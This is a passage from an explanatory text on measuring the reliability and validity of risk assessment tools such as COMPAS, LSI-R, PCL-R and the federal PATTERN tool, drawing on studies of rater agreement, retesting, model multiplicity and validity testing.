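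Consistency is enough if one rater scores everybody and the agency only needs to rank them. If different officers score different defendants and a court applies a cutoff of 45, the middle person's label depends on who scored them. Räz uses the agreement version because courts usually turn scores into risk levels or decisions. An ordinary correlation between the two raters' scores would also be 1 in this example, so a study that reports only a correlation can miss a harsh rater.

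Evaluators also have to choose whether to estimate the reliability of one rater or of an average over several. If the variance between people is 60 and the error variance is 40, a single score has a reliability of 60/100, or 0.60. Averaging two raters' scores halves the error variance and raises the reliability to 60/80, or 0.75. An agency that scores each person once gets a reliability of 0.60, even if a study reports 0.75 for the average of two raters. Guidelines often label ranges of the ICC, such as "excellent" above 0.9, but Räz rejects these labels as arbitrary.

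### The same errors in two racial groups

Real inter-rater data are scarce, partly because a second rater has to repeat all the work, so Räz simulated the second rater. The data come from the news organization ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS and cover 6,167 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 2,100 were White and 4,067 were not. They don't include the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, so Räz replaced COMPAS with a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) fitted to predict a new arrest within two years from charges, criminal history and personal details.

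Räz then copied the data and introduced errors into the copy, as if a careless second rater had filled it in. Räz raised the share of entries exposed to error from 0 to 30 percent in steps of one point. Errors flipped yes-or-no entries, such as whether the charge was a felony, and changed numbers, such as age and the count of prior offenses, by a random amount with a variance of 1, 5 or 10. The error rate was the same for both racial groups, and Räz did not alter race itself. At each error rate, Räz compared the model's predictions from the original data with those from the altered copy.

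| Statistic | Error variance 1 | Error variance 5 | Error variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | No systematic gap | White defendants mostly lower | White defendants lower |
| PABAK | Non-White defendants lower | Non-White defendants lower | Non-White defendants lower |
| ICC for agreement | White defendants lower | White defendants lower | White defendants lower |

Which group looked less reliably scored therefore depended on the statistic. PABAK only rescales percent agreement, so its result means that the same rate of errors changed the label for a larger share of non-White defendants. But the model gave White defendants the high label less often, which raised their chance agreement and lowered their kappa. Using the formula that links kappa and PABAK, Räz traced most of the difference between the two statistics to prevalence. The ICC, which uses scores instead of labels, was lower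 for White defendants. Räz conjectures that this was because their average score was lower.

Percent agreement or PABAK is better for finding which group's labels change most after identical mistakes. Kappa and the ICC compare the errors with the variation inside each group, so they are less suitable for comparing groups when one varies more than another. Räz adds that a gap in reliability between groups needn't mean that raters discriminate, since the rater in this simulation treated both groups alike.

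The simulation is a proof of concept. Räz says that the errors were somewhat artificial and that a systematic gap can still be too small to matter. The results are better evidence for the direction of the gaps than for their size, and they differed a little in some versions of the experiment. When Räz ruled out impossible values, such as a negative number of prior offenses, the PABAK gap closed as the errors grew. With errors only in the yes-or-no entries, the PABAK gap widened and kappa had no systematic gap. Räz proposes combining a small real study, to find out which mistakes raters make, with a simulation to apply those mistakes to a larger dataset.

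### The same case at two times

*Test-retest reliability* is agreement between scores given to the same unchanged case at different times. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A teacher's skill is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the model looks unreliable. The reliability of risk scores is harder to judge because people's circumstances change. Someone who loses a job and an apartment between two assessments may have become more likely to reoffend, in which case their score should rise.

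The simplest precaution against real change between scorings is to keep the gap short. But if the gap is too short, people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes the tool look more reliable than it is. A few weeks is a reasonable compromise for an interview. The evaluator should also decide in advance who does the second scoring. If a new officer does it, the results mix differences between officers with changes over time. If the same officer does it, they may remember the first assessment and score the second more like it.

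Evaluators can also separately check items that should stay fixed or change only in known ways. A person's age at first arrest is fixed, so if it is recorded as 16 in March and 19 in April, at least one entry is wrong. The number of past convictions can rise but shouldn't fall unless a court has cleared one. Because the COMPAS violence formula subtracts points for current age, an evaluator who retests people after a year should recalculate the second score with the original age to remove the effect of aging.

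Some items, such as housing, work and friends, can really change between the two scorings. The evaluator can check other records for events in that period, such as a move, a new job or an arrest, and compare people who had such an event with people who didn't. Score changes among people without a recorded event are more likely to be errors, although some real changes are never recorded.

A third scoring can separate error from change mathematically. Suppose the tool has the same reliability ρ every time, and true scores correlate at s₁₂ between the first and second scorings and at s₂₃ between the second and third. If the first true score affects the third only through the second, those two correlate at s₁₂ × s₂₃. Random error multiplies every observed correlation by ρ, so

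r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the reliability, ρ = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃. If the observed correlations are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.648, the reliability is 0.80, and true scores correlate at 0.90 from one scoring to the next. An evaluator with only two scorings would have seen a correlation of 0.72 and attributed some of the real change to measurement error. The method fails if people remember their answers, because the errors in different rounds are then correlated.

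Some automated systems allow a retest without a second interview. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers of Universal Credit could have checked whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever day the one-month assessment period began. The wages are already in the records, so the test only requires changing the start date.

### Why internal consistency is a poor substitute

Because repeated scoring is expensive, many studies report *internal consistency* instead, the degree to which the items in a questionnaire go together. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*. For k items it is

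α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items have equal variances and an average correlation of r̄ with one another, this becomes

α = k × r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Like the composite reliability described earlier, alpha needs only one round of answers. It suits questions that all reflect one trait. For example, a depressed person should answer most questions about depression in a similar way, and if the answers are scattered, the questions are probably poor. A risk checklist, however, usually collects separate factors that each add something to the prediction, such as age, drug use and unstable housing. These factors can be unrelated without making the checklist worse.

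If a checklist has ten uncorrelated yes-or-no items, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, so alpha is zero. Two raters could still agree on every item for every person, and a retest could give identical scores. By contrast, prior arrests, prior convictions and prior jail terms all come from the same criminal record, so they correlate strongly and raise alpha. One mistake in that record can make all three items wrong without making them inconsistent.

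Alpha also rises with the number of items. With an average correlation of only 0.10 between items, ten items give an alpha of 0.53 and forty give 0.82. Räz quotes Christopher Baird's 2009 complaint that much of the evidence on the reliability of popular risk models "addresses the wrong issue (internal consistency)". Jacobs and Wallach leave the related idea of inter-item reliability out of their framework because they found no fairness-related harms that it would probably have exposed. Alpha is still useful for a single scale within a larger assessment, such as a set of questions about one attitude.

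### Rebuilding the model

These tests all use the same model. To find out how much the prediction for a person depends on which past cases were used to set the weights, an evaluator can draw many new samples from the original data, build a model on each, and compare the models' predictions for that person.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this with the ProPublica data. They measured *self-consistency*, the chance that two of the rebuilt models agree about a person. If B models make a yes-or-no prediction, with B₀ predicting no and B₁ predicting yes, then

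self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. In one test, 100 logistic regressions all predicted that one defendant would reoffend but split over another. In a larger test, Cooper and colleagues built 101 random forests, more flexible models that each combine many decision trees. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 18 or 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the rest. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the models split almost evenly. The distribution of self-consistency was nearly identical for White and non-White defendants.

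Cooper and colleagues call the evenly split predictions arbitrary because the outcome depends on which sample the developer happened to use. They propose letting the models vote and giving no prediction when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. At 0.75, the random forests would have given no prediction for almost half the people in the COMPAS data. A court would then need another way to decide those cases, though the models would often have been wrong about them.

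These models share data with COMPAS but are not COMPAS, so the figures are weak evidence about Northpointe's own formula. A yes-or-no prediction can also flip after a very small change in the estimated probability. If half the models give someone a 49 percent chance and the other half 51 percent, a cutoff at 50 splits the models evenly even though their estimates are nearly the same, so evaluators should publish the spread of the probabilities as well as the yes-or-no predictions.

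Random variation between models also affects audits for racial disparity. Cooper and colleagues trained models whose error rates for the same group differed widely. An auditor who builds one or a few models may find a disparity that another model trained by the same procedure wouldn't have.

Developers also make choices that stay the same when the sample changes, such as the data source, the predictors and the number of risk levels. Greene and colleagues use the term *predictive inconsistency* for cases where conceptually justified but technically different choices lead to different scores for the same person. For one Minnesota prison tool, the developer considered more than 100 predictors and kept eight. Studies have defined recidivism as arrest, conviction or imprisonment, for felonies, misdemeanors or minor ordinance violations, over two, three or five years, from four different starting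 points, with or without events in other states. Taking one option from each list gives 216 possible definitions.

Greene and colleagues mention *State v. Gordon*, a 2018 case in Iowa. SOTIPS put the defendant at high risk of another sexual offense, while another tool, the STATIC-99R, put him at average risk. Part of the conflict may come from the labels, since SOTIPS has three risk categories and the STATIC-99R has five. But a judge who saw only one result would have had no sign that the other existed.

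To measure this kind of variation, Greene and colleagues propose a *multiverse analysis*. Developers list the reasonable options at each step, build a model for every combination, and check how much a person's scores vary across the models. Someone rated high risk by nearly all the models has a stable result, while someone whose risk level depends on how missing data are handled does not. Greene and colleagues expect some inconsistency in a society where people reasonably disagree, but they suggest that an agency might decline to use a tool whose inconsistency exceeds agreed limits.

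But some of these differences aren't random error. A model of arrests and a model of convictions have different targets, so both may be accurate even when they give the same person different scores. Averaging the scores wouldn't bring the result closer to one true value. Evaluators should first fix the definition of the construct and the recorded outcome, and then vary the remaining choices, such as the sample, the algorithm and the handling of missing data. Score changes at that second stage are a reliability problem, while differences between definitions are a question of validity.

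### Tools built on language models

Language models can give different answers to identical input, so testing their reliability requires rerunning them unchanged. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent the same requests to current commercial models through fourteen services and asked whether medical device documents met a requirement. Twelve of the fourteen changed at least one verdict over two days. An open model on a server set up to prevent such variation gave identical output all 700 times, so the variation is partly due to engineering. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic, and 5.4 percent changed topic at least once in five unchanged runs. Eight reasonable configurations had accuracies between 68 and 70 percent but disagreed on 24 percent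 of the questions. In social services, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, had two small language models rank real homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability. The correlation between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, though part of the difference arose because each run compared a random 40 percent of the possible pairs. A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), also counted contradictions within a run, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, so an agency that checked only for contradictions would have picked a less repeatable model.

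## How reliable criminal justice tools are in use

Researchers have rarely run these tests on the tools that courts and prisons use. Sarah Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 53 American studies of 19 instruments, and Räz quotes their finding that only two reported inter-rater reliability. For COMPAS, Räz found one test-retest study but no published inter-rater study, which would show how often two officers give the same defendant the same decile. An earlier publication had mentioned plans for two inter-rater studies, but neither seems to have appeared by the time Räz wrote in 2024, a quarter of a century after the first version of COMPAS.

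Cost probably explains much of this, since a study of prediction needs only old scores and arrest records.

### Pretrial, probation and prison staff

The Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool has seven items, such as unemployment, drug use and missed court dates. The item scores add up to a total from 0 to 9, which corresponds to a low, moderate or high risk level. Kennealy (2018), in *Are Pretrial Services Officers Reliable in Rating Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools?*, tested the tool in a county agency in a large southwestern state. Kennealy drew five cases at random from each of 21 officers, and two supervisors rescored the 103 cases that had complete files.

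Officers and supervisors agreed at least 92 percent of the time on each of the seven items. But small disagreements add up, so they reached the same total for only 74.5 percent of defendants. That is close to the 73 percent expected if the disagreements were unrelated, which is the product of the seven agreement rates. They chose the same risk level for 83.3 percent of defendants, so about one in six would have had a different risk level if a supervisor had done the scoring. The weighted kappa for risk level, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.72.

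Kennealy concludes that officers can score the tool reliably, which seems fair for agreement on a written file. But the disagreements were partly systematic, with supervisors tending to score higher. Their average total was 2.78, compared with 2.54 for officers, and the average risk levels imply that when the two disagreed on the level, the supervisor's was usually higher. Most of the gap in totals comes from two items, employment and recent drug use.

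The supervisors also worked from the officers' own interview notes, and sharing a file tends to raise agreement. Kennealy is somewhat reassured that agreement was about as good on the interview items as on the criminal history items, but this is weak reassurance because the notes would have helped mainly with the interview items.

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) relies more heavily on interviews and covers ten areas linked to offending. In *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*, Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues (2004) gave 167 practitioners a three-day training course, then asked them all to score the same written description of an offender. Average agreement ranged from acceptable to very high across the ten areas. This was close to a best case, since the practitioners were newly trained and read the same text. Because the study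 used only one offender, it also couldn't estimate how well the tool distinguishes between people.

Results from practice are less encouraging. *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a policy brief from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, cites a 2014 study by Rocque and Plummer-Beale that found an ICC of 0.65 for the LSI-R. At that level, about a third of the variance in scores comes from differences between raters and other error. The brief also cites a 2003 study for Pennsylvania's parole board as finding relatively low agreement.

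*An Examination of the Inter-Rater Reliability and Rater Accuracy* (Labrecque, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) studied trained raters who used the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a tool from the same family. The raters' agreement was adequate to strong across the tool's sections, but their accuracy varied widely from item to item. Raters can agree on a wrong score when they share a misunderstanding.

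Few studies have checked whether real raters agree less often about some groups than about others, and Räz knew of none that had found such a gap. One study of the LSI-R and another tool examined predictive validity by race but reported rater agreement only for the whole sample. The gaps that Räz found with a simulated rater therefore remain untested with real raters.

### Researchers and practitioners on the same guidelines

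Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Extremism Risk Guidelines (ERG22+) for people convicted of terrorism or other extremist offenses. The assessor marks 22 factors as strongly present, partly present or not present, and then rates the person's intent, capability and engagement with a cause. No formula combines these ratings. In *Inter-rater reliability of the Extremism Risk Guidelines 22+ (ERG 22+)*, Powis, Randhawa-Horne and colleagues (2019) tested agreement between raters twice, once with researchers and once with practitioners.

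Two researchers, each with more than five years' experience of the guidelines, independently scored 50 real cases. Weighted kappas for the factors and overall ratings ranged from 0.81 to 1. In addition, 33 trained practitioners scored two cases that psychologists had written for the study. The intraclass correlation was 0.48 for "Mr G", a right-wing extremist, and 0.60 for "Mr H", an Islamist. The practitioners' agreement statistics for the intent factors were lower, between 0.14 and 0.29.

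Practitioners varied widely in how closely they matched the ratings that the case writers intended, with individual kappas of 0.17 to 1.00 for Mr G and 0.19 to 1.00 for Mr H. Agreement on the factor "harmful end objectives", meaning that the person's goal itself requires harm, was only about 50 percent in both cases. Powis and colleagues suggest that its definition is too close to that of "harmful means to an end", a willingness to do harm for the cause. They recommend clearer wording and more training.

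These figures probably overstate the gap between researchers and practitioners. The researchers read files that an earlier assessor had already organized, while the psychologists had designed Mr G and Mr H to be difficult. Each case also involved only one man, so the ICC was calculated across the factors of a single assessment and isn't equivalent to an ICC across many people. Experience may matter too, since the 25 practitioners with the most practice did better than the other eight on Mr G, though not on Mr H.

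### Experts in commitment hearings

In some American states, a judge or jury can confine a person in a secure facility after their prison sentence ends if they decide that the person is a sexually violent predator. Miller, Otto and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, measured agreement between the professionals who score people for these hearings. The ICC was 0.78 for the Static-99, 0.74 for the Minnesota Sex Offender Screening Tool–Revised (MnSOST-R) and 0.60 for the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). All three were lower than the figures in the tools' manuals.

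The PCL-R is the most subjective of the three. A clinician reads the person's records, interviews them, and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is a total of 30. Some items concern behavior, such as juvenile delinquency, and others concern traits, such as lack of remorse. Ismail and Looman (2016) review earlier studies of the tool and add their own in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*.

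| Who scored the PCL-R | ICC for the total score |
|---|---|
| Opposing experts in 23 Texas commitment cases | 0.39 |
| Evaluators hired by a Florida state department for commitment cases | 0.60 |
| Government-appointed evaluators of 27 life prisoners in Sweden | 0.70 |
| Clinicians at two Canadian prison facilities, 178 men | 0.90 |

The Texas figure is the best-known evidence of *adversarial allegiance*, the tendency of experts' scores to lean toward the side that hired them. Lawyers might produce the same pattern by choosing experts who already tend to score high or low. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues ruled this out with an experiment. They hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. Each expert met for 15 minutes with a supposed lawyer from that side. Those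 who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

Experts' allegiance to the side that hired them makes differences between raters systematic. Suppose that prosecution experts score people 3 points too high on average and defense experts 3 points too low. A man with a true value of 28 will then average 31 with prosecution experts, which is above the cutoff, and 25 with defense experts. If the prosecution hires three more experts, the average of its experts' scores will tend to be closer to 31.

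Allegiance to one side explains only part of the disagreement between evaluators. One study added independent evaluators to 44 Texas cases and attributed 28 percent of the variability in PCL-R scores to allegiance, and 34 percent of the differences between raters to individual scoring habits. In a larger sample of Canadian court cases, experts on the same side also agreed poorly. The Florida evaluators worked for neither side, and their agreement was still only 0.60.

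Ismail and Looman's own study shows that practitioners can do much better. Clinicians at an intake unit in Ontario scored 178 men convicted of sexual offenses, and clinicians at a treatment center scored them again, typically about two years later. The ICC was 0.90, slightly higher than the figure in the manual, and it was about as high for men reassessed after more than 35 months as for those reassessed within 19 months. Both teams had the same trainers, clinicians typically consulted a colleague before settling on a score, and neither team worked for a party to a lawsuit. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, but together they make it hard to blame the PCL-R alone for the results in Texas.

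Among the 96 men who scored 25 or more at intake, the ICC was only 0.63, probably due more to the narrower range of scores than to less consistent scoring. The difference between a man's two scores had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which implies a standard error of measurement of about 2.3 (3.3/√2), so a man who scores 31 could easily get 29 from the next clinician. An error of that size is consistent with both ICCs if the high scorers' scores had a standard deviation of 3.8, which is plausible for scores between 25 and 38. People in commitment hearings may also have mostly high scores, which could explain part of the Florida result.

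### Staff against software in Minnesota

Minnesota's prisons began using the Minnesota Screening Tool Assessing Recidivism Risk (MnSTARR) in 2013, with caseworkers scoring it by hand. In *Effects of Automating Recidivism Risk Assessment on Reliability*, Duwe and Rocque (2017) compared the caseworkers' scores for people released in 2014 with scores that software produced from the corrections department's data. The ICC between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, which many guidelines would call excellent, but the automated scores predicted reoffending better.

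To see how much disagreement affected prediction, Duwe and Rocque divided the men into five groups by how closely the two methods agreed. Where the ICC was between 0.60 and 0.74, the caseworkers' scores had an AUC 0.05 lower than the automated scores for the same men. Duwe and Rocque estimated that, among Minnesota's roughly 8,000 releases, a hand-scored tool with this level of agreement would make over 1,000 more classification errors a year than an automated one. The estimate is for a hypothetical tool because the MnSTARR's overall ICCs were higher.

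The study is good evidence that careless or inconsistent scoring reduces accuracy, because both methods scored the same people. It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. Duwe worked for the department that had developed the tool and was automating it, and the two researchers call their findings "somewhat preliminary". Their ICC compares a caseworker with a program, so it doesn't measure how well two caseworkers would agree.

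Duwe and Rocque also recommend replacing subjective items with ones that a database can supply. For example, instead of asking whether a prisoner is a "social isolate", a tool could record whether the prisoner received any visits. Two raters would rarely disagree about that. But a prisoner whose family lives far away or can't afford the trip would look isolated, however strong their relationship is. The change makes the item more reliable but may make it a worse measure of isolation.

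### Coding errors in the federal prison tool

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring everyone in its custody with PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) in January 2020. The tool rates each person's risk of reoffending as minimum, low, medium or high, and the rating affects how much time they can earn toward early release. The law that created PATTERN requires annual reviews, so its errors are unusually well documented.

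The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) compares the risk levels that staff had scored by hand with those that a computer program calculated from prison data. The two differed for more than 20 percent of the people in custody on November 28, 2020. Staff had entered only the final level into the system, so researchers checked a sample of paper forms to find the causes. Mistakes were most common in complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and completed programs, but also occurred in simple ones.

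The Federal Bureau of Prisons fully automated its risk-assessment tool, PATTERN, in August 2021. Software now takes the information from prison databases, which removes disagreements between staff. Automation could not remove the other errors that outside consultants had already found by reading the developers' data, code and documents.

One group of errors was in the published scoring instructions, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). On the scale for violent reoffending by women, the instructions assigned 20 points instead of 10 to the highest category of criminal history, and 20 points were enough for medium risk. Two officers who followed those instructions carefully would have given a woman in that category the same wrong score.

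Another group of errors was in the data that the developers had used to set the weights:

- They counted people who had joined a program as having completed it.
- They counted each day of work in federal prison industries as a separate completed work program.
- They gave people who had finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment credit only for the nonresidential kind, which earned a smaller reduction in the score.
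- They measured age and several other items at release, though staff score them at the time of assessment.

When the consultants corrected the data and re-estimated the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed. About 10.9 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women moved to a different risk level. Of these, 5,130 men and 348 women crossed the line between low and medium risk, which matters most for early release. Among those men, 2,337 moved up to medium and 2,793 moved down to low.

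Before comparing the two versions, the consultants and the Bureau's researchers separately calculated everyone's scores and got matching results. This showed that both teams applied the old formula consistently, but not that its weights were right. A routine check of how well the scores predicted outcomes would not have exposed the problem either, because the AUC was similar before the correction (0.77 to 0.79) and after it (0.75 to 0.79).

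The corrected version of PATTERN took effect only in the spring of 2022. The first version of the January 2021 review included a plan to reassess 14,170 people whose risk level differed between the old and the provisional new weights. A revised version limited this to the 1,745 people affected by the errors in the scoring instructions, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. The National Institute of Justice argues that the errors did not affect people's ability to earn time credits, since the pandemic had disrupted the programs. But the Bureau also used PATTERN scores as one of several factors in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic.

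According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), differences in prediction between racial groups were already present in the original data, and the corrected version neither worsened nor resolved them.

Automation also makes the scores depend on what staff enter in the databases. According to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), staff now press a button, and the software pulls the data and produces the reassessment. GAO found inaccuracies in the Bureau of Prisons' records of program participation, which officials attributed to data entry errors. GAO did not report that these inaccuracies had made any risk scores wrong, but completing certain programs lowers a person's score. If a clerk fails to record a completed course, the software will leave it out of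 every reassessment until someone corrects the entry.

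## How to test construct validity

A prison system can remove nearly all random error by using software to calculate every score from accurate records, and still measure the wrong thing. Scoring people again won't reveal the problem, so evaluators need other evidence that a score reflects its construct. Jacobs and Wallach sort that evidence into seven aspects of construct validity: face, content, convergent, discriminant, predictive, hypothesis and consequential. The early checks need little more than the tool's documentation and some scored cases, while testing consequential validity requires data from actual use. A tool can do well on one aspect and badly on another, so evaluators have to weigh the results together.

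### Face and content validity

*Face validity* is the degree to which scores look plausible. Evaluators can show a few dozen scored cases to people who know the work, such as probation officers and defense lawyers, and have them mark the scores that look wrong. A tool fails if they can't make sense of many of its results. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, give the example of software meant to predict criminality from photographs of faces, an idea that extensive research has discredited. They treat face validity as a very weak requirement. An evaluator can reject a measure that lacks it, but a plausible score may still be wrong. Evaluators can also wrongly reject a good score because it looks implausible. COMPAS's third-decile score for the 51-year-old man with five violent prior arrests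 looks like a mistake to anyone who forgets that people generally commit less violence as they get older.

*Content validity* is the degree to which an operationalization captures the whole construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into three parts.

Contestedness concerns whether people agree on what the construct means. Evaluators can collect written definitions from caseworkers, judges and the people who receive scores, and compare them with the developer's definition. Coston and colleagues point out that child welfare staff who screen reports may want to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect. A score that targets only one will rank some families badly for the other. Some research traditions require a single agreed meaning before anyone starts measuring. Jacobs and Wallach think developers need only state which meaning they chose, since people will want to measure contested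 things anyway. By that standard, a tool fails if its developers never state a meaning, or if an agency uses the score as though it had a different one.

*Substantive validity* requires the tool to include the observable properties that belong to the construct, and no others. To test this, the evaluator writes down the reason for including each item and the recorded outcome. According to Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a measure can fail in two ways. It can leave out something important (*construct underrepresentation*), or it can let something outside the construct affect its scores (*construct-irrelevant variance*). The recorded outcome in COMPAS has both faults, since police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people. A questionnaire's format can also distort scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, and a long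 written risk questionnaire could similarly distort the score of a defendant who reads poorly.

An item doesn't have to cause the outcome directly. Coston and colleagues accept race as a risk factor for dying of COVID-19 because it could plausibly affect that risk through access to health care. They object to items whose connection with the outcome is purely accidental.

Messick uses "substantive" in a slightly different sense, to refer to whether people go through the mental process that the test assumes. Evaluators can check this by asking people to think aloud as they answer. If defendants answer a question about their friends' arrests by guessing what the officer wants to hear, the question measures caution rather than criminal associates.

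*Structural validity* concerns how the tool combines its items. Many checklists add points, so a child with a broken arm and no other warning sign could score lower than a child with four minor ones. Messick raises this problem with total scores in education, where strength in one skill can hide weakness in another, and suggests considering separate cutoffs or minimum requirements. To test a tool's structure, an evaluator can group past cases by combinations of items and compare the rate of the recorded outcome in each group with the rate the formula implies. If drug use adds two points at every age but is associated with new arrests only among people under 30, the formula has the wrong structure, even if its average error is small.

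### Convergent and discriminant validity

*Convergent validity* is the degree to which a score correlates with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach add that there should already be a good case for the validity of those other measures, which is a hard condition to meet for risk tools. They also quote Quinn and colleagues' point that a new measure invites suspicion if it differs from an established one and is probably unnecessary if it matches exactly. Evaluators should therefore study the cases where the two disagree. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low score from a statistical model but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. A risk tool would fail in a similar way if it gave high scores to many people whom several good independent measures put at low risk.

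Agreement between two measures can make them look more valid than they are when they share a flaw, as Jacobs and Wallach warn about COMPAS and other tools built on arrests. Suppose, in a simple model, that each of two tools adds up a person's offending, the police attention the person gets, and a random error of its own. Offending has a variance of 1, each random error has a variance of 0.5, and police attention is unrelated to offending.

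| | Police attention is the same for everyone | Police attention has a variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two tools | 1/1.5 = 0.67 | 2/2.5 = 0.80 |
| Correlation of each tool with offending | 1/√1.5 = 0.82 | 1/√2.5 = 0.63 |

When police attention varies, the tools agree more with each other and less with actual offending. An evaluator who had read how both tools define the outcome would know to distrust the 0.80. A better comparison would use confidential surveys in which people report their own offenses. People may lie or forget, but these errors probably depend less on where the police patrol.

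*Discriminant validity* is the degree to which a score does not capture constructs other than the one it is meant to measure. Measures of unrelated constructs shouldn't correlate, and measures of related constructs should correlate only as much as the constructs do. The evaluator lists things the tool might be measuring by mistake, such as poverty or contact with officials, and checks how strongly the scores correlate with them. A child welfare score would fail if it correlated more strongly with a family's past contact with social services than with any sign of harm to the child. Too low a correlation can also be a warning sign, and Jacobs and Wallach note that a measure of socioeconomic status would look wrong in the United States if it did not correlate with race.

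Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, discuss a 1936 study in which the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined a test of "social intelligence" alongside a test of mental alertness. Three of the social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally lower than their correlations with subtests of mental alertness. The results gave no reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

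Tests of risk tools rarely produce such a clear result. Poverty may really increase the danger to a child, so a good score should correlate with it to some degree, but nobody knows how strongly.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant validity together. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table. They need more than one method because every score depends partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it.

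Suppose a probation agency measures tendency to violence and severity of drug problems, once through officers' interviews and once from official records. The correlations here are invented, and the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Violence, interview | Drugs, interview | Violence, records | Drugs, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, interview | (0.85) | | | |
| Drugs, interview | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
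| Violence, records | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Drugs, records | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree well enough to be worth further study. Here they correlate at 0.45 for violence and 0.50 for drugs, which is evidence of convergent validity.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods. They are, since the latter are only 0.20 and 0.25.
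- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. They aren't. Officers' ratings of violence correlate at 0.60 with their own ratings of drug problems, and at only 0.45 with violence in the records.
- The traits should have the same pattern of relationships whichever method the agency uses. Checking this takes at least three traits, because two traits have only one relationship.

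The third result suggests that the method strongly affects the scores. An officer who dislikes someone may rate that person worse on everything. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, and Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to E. L. Thorndike. In 1920, he thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality was unreasonably high. The records could have a similar problem if heavy policing leads to more arrests of both kinds.

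Real tests often did worse than this example. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and their ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. When Campbell and Fiske compared these ratings with a word-association test of the same four traits, the two measures of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. They wrote that the evidence they had collected was probably poorer than most psychologists would have expected.

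The matrix works best with independent methods. If officers read the file before the interview, their interview ratings will correlate more strongly with the records, both for the same trait and for different traits. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend comparing the same-trait correlation, here 0.45, with the different-trait correlations, here 0.20 and 0.25, rather than looking at the size of the 0.45 alone. They thought such relative evidence might be all that researchers could hope for in practice.

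Whether something counts as trait or method also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A tendency to deny everything distorts scores on a drug scale, but a dishonesty scale should detect it.

### Coston's falsification test

Most agencies can't fill in such a matrix, because they have one risk score and only one record of anything it might be confused with. Coston designed a test for this situation. It follows the idea, from the philosophers Karl Popper and Deborah Mayo, that a claim gains support by surviving a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. With one score and a set of yes-or-no facts about each person, the test works as follows:

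1. The evaluator chooses a permissible outcome, a reasonable stand-in for the construct, and an impermissible one, which the score shouldn't be predicting. For a child welfare score, treatment in hospital for an injury might be permissible and past use of public benefits impermissible. The impermissible outcome can also be a trait such as race.
2. The evaluator sets aside a random part of the data and uses it to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. The formula is p = 1/(1 + exp(A × s + B)), where s is the score, p is the estimated probability of the outcome, and A and B take the values that fit that outcome best.
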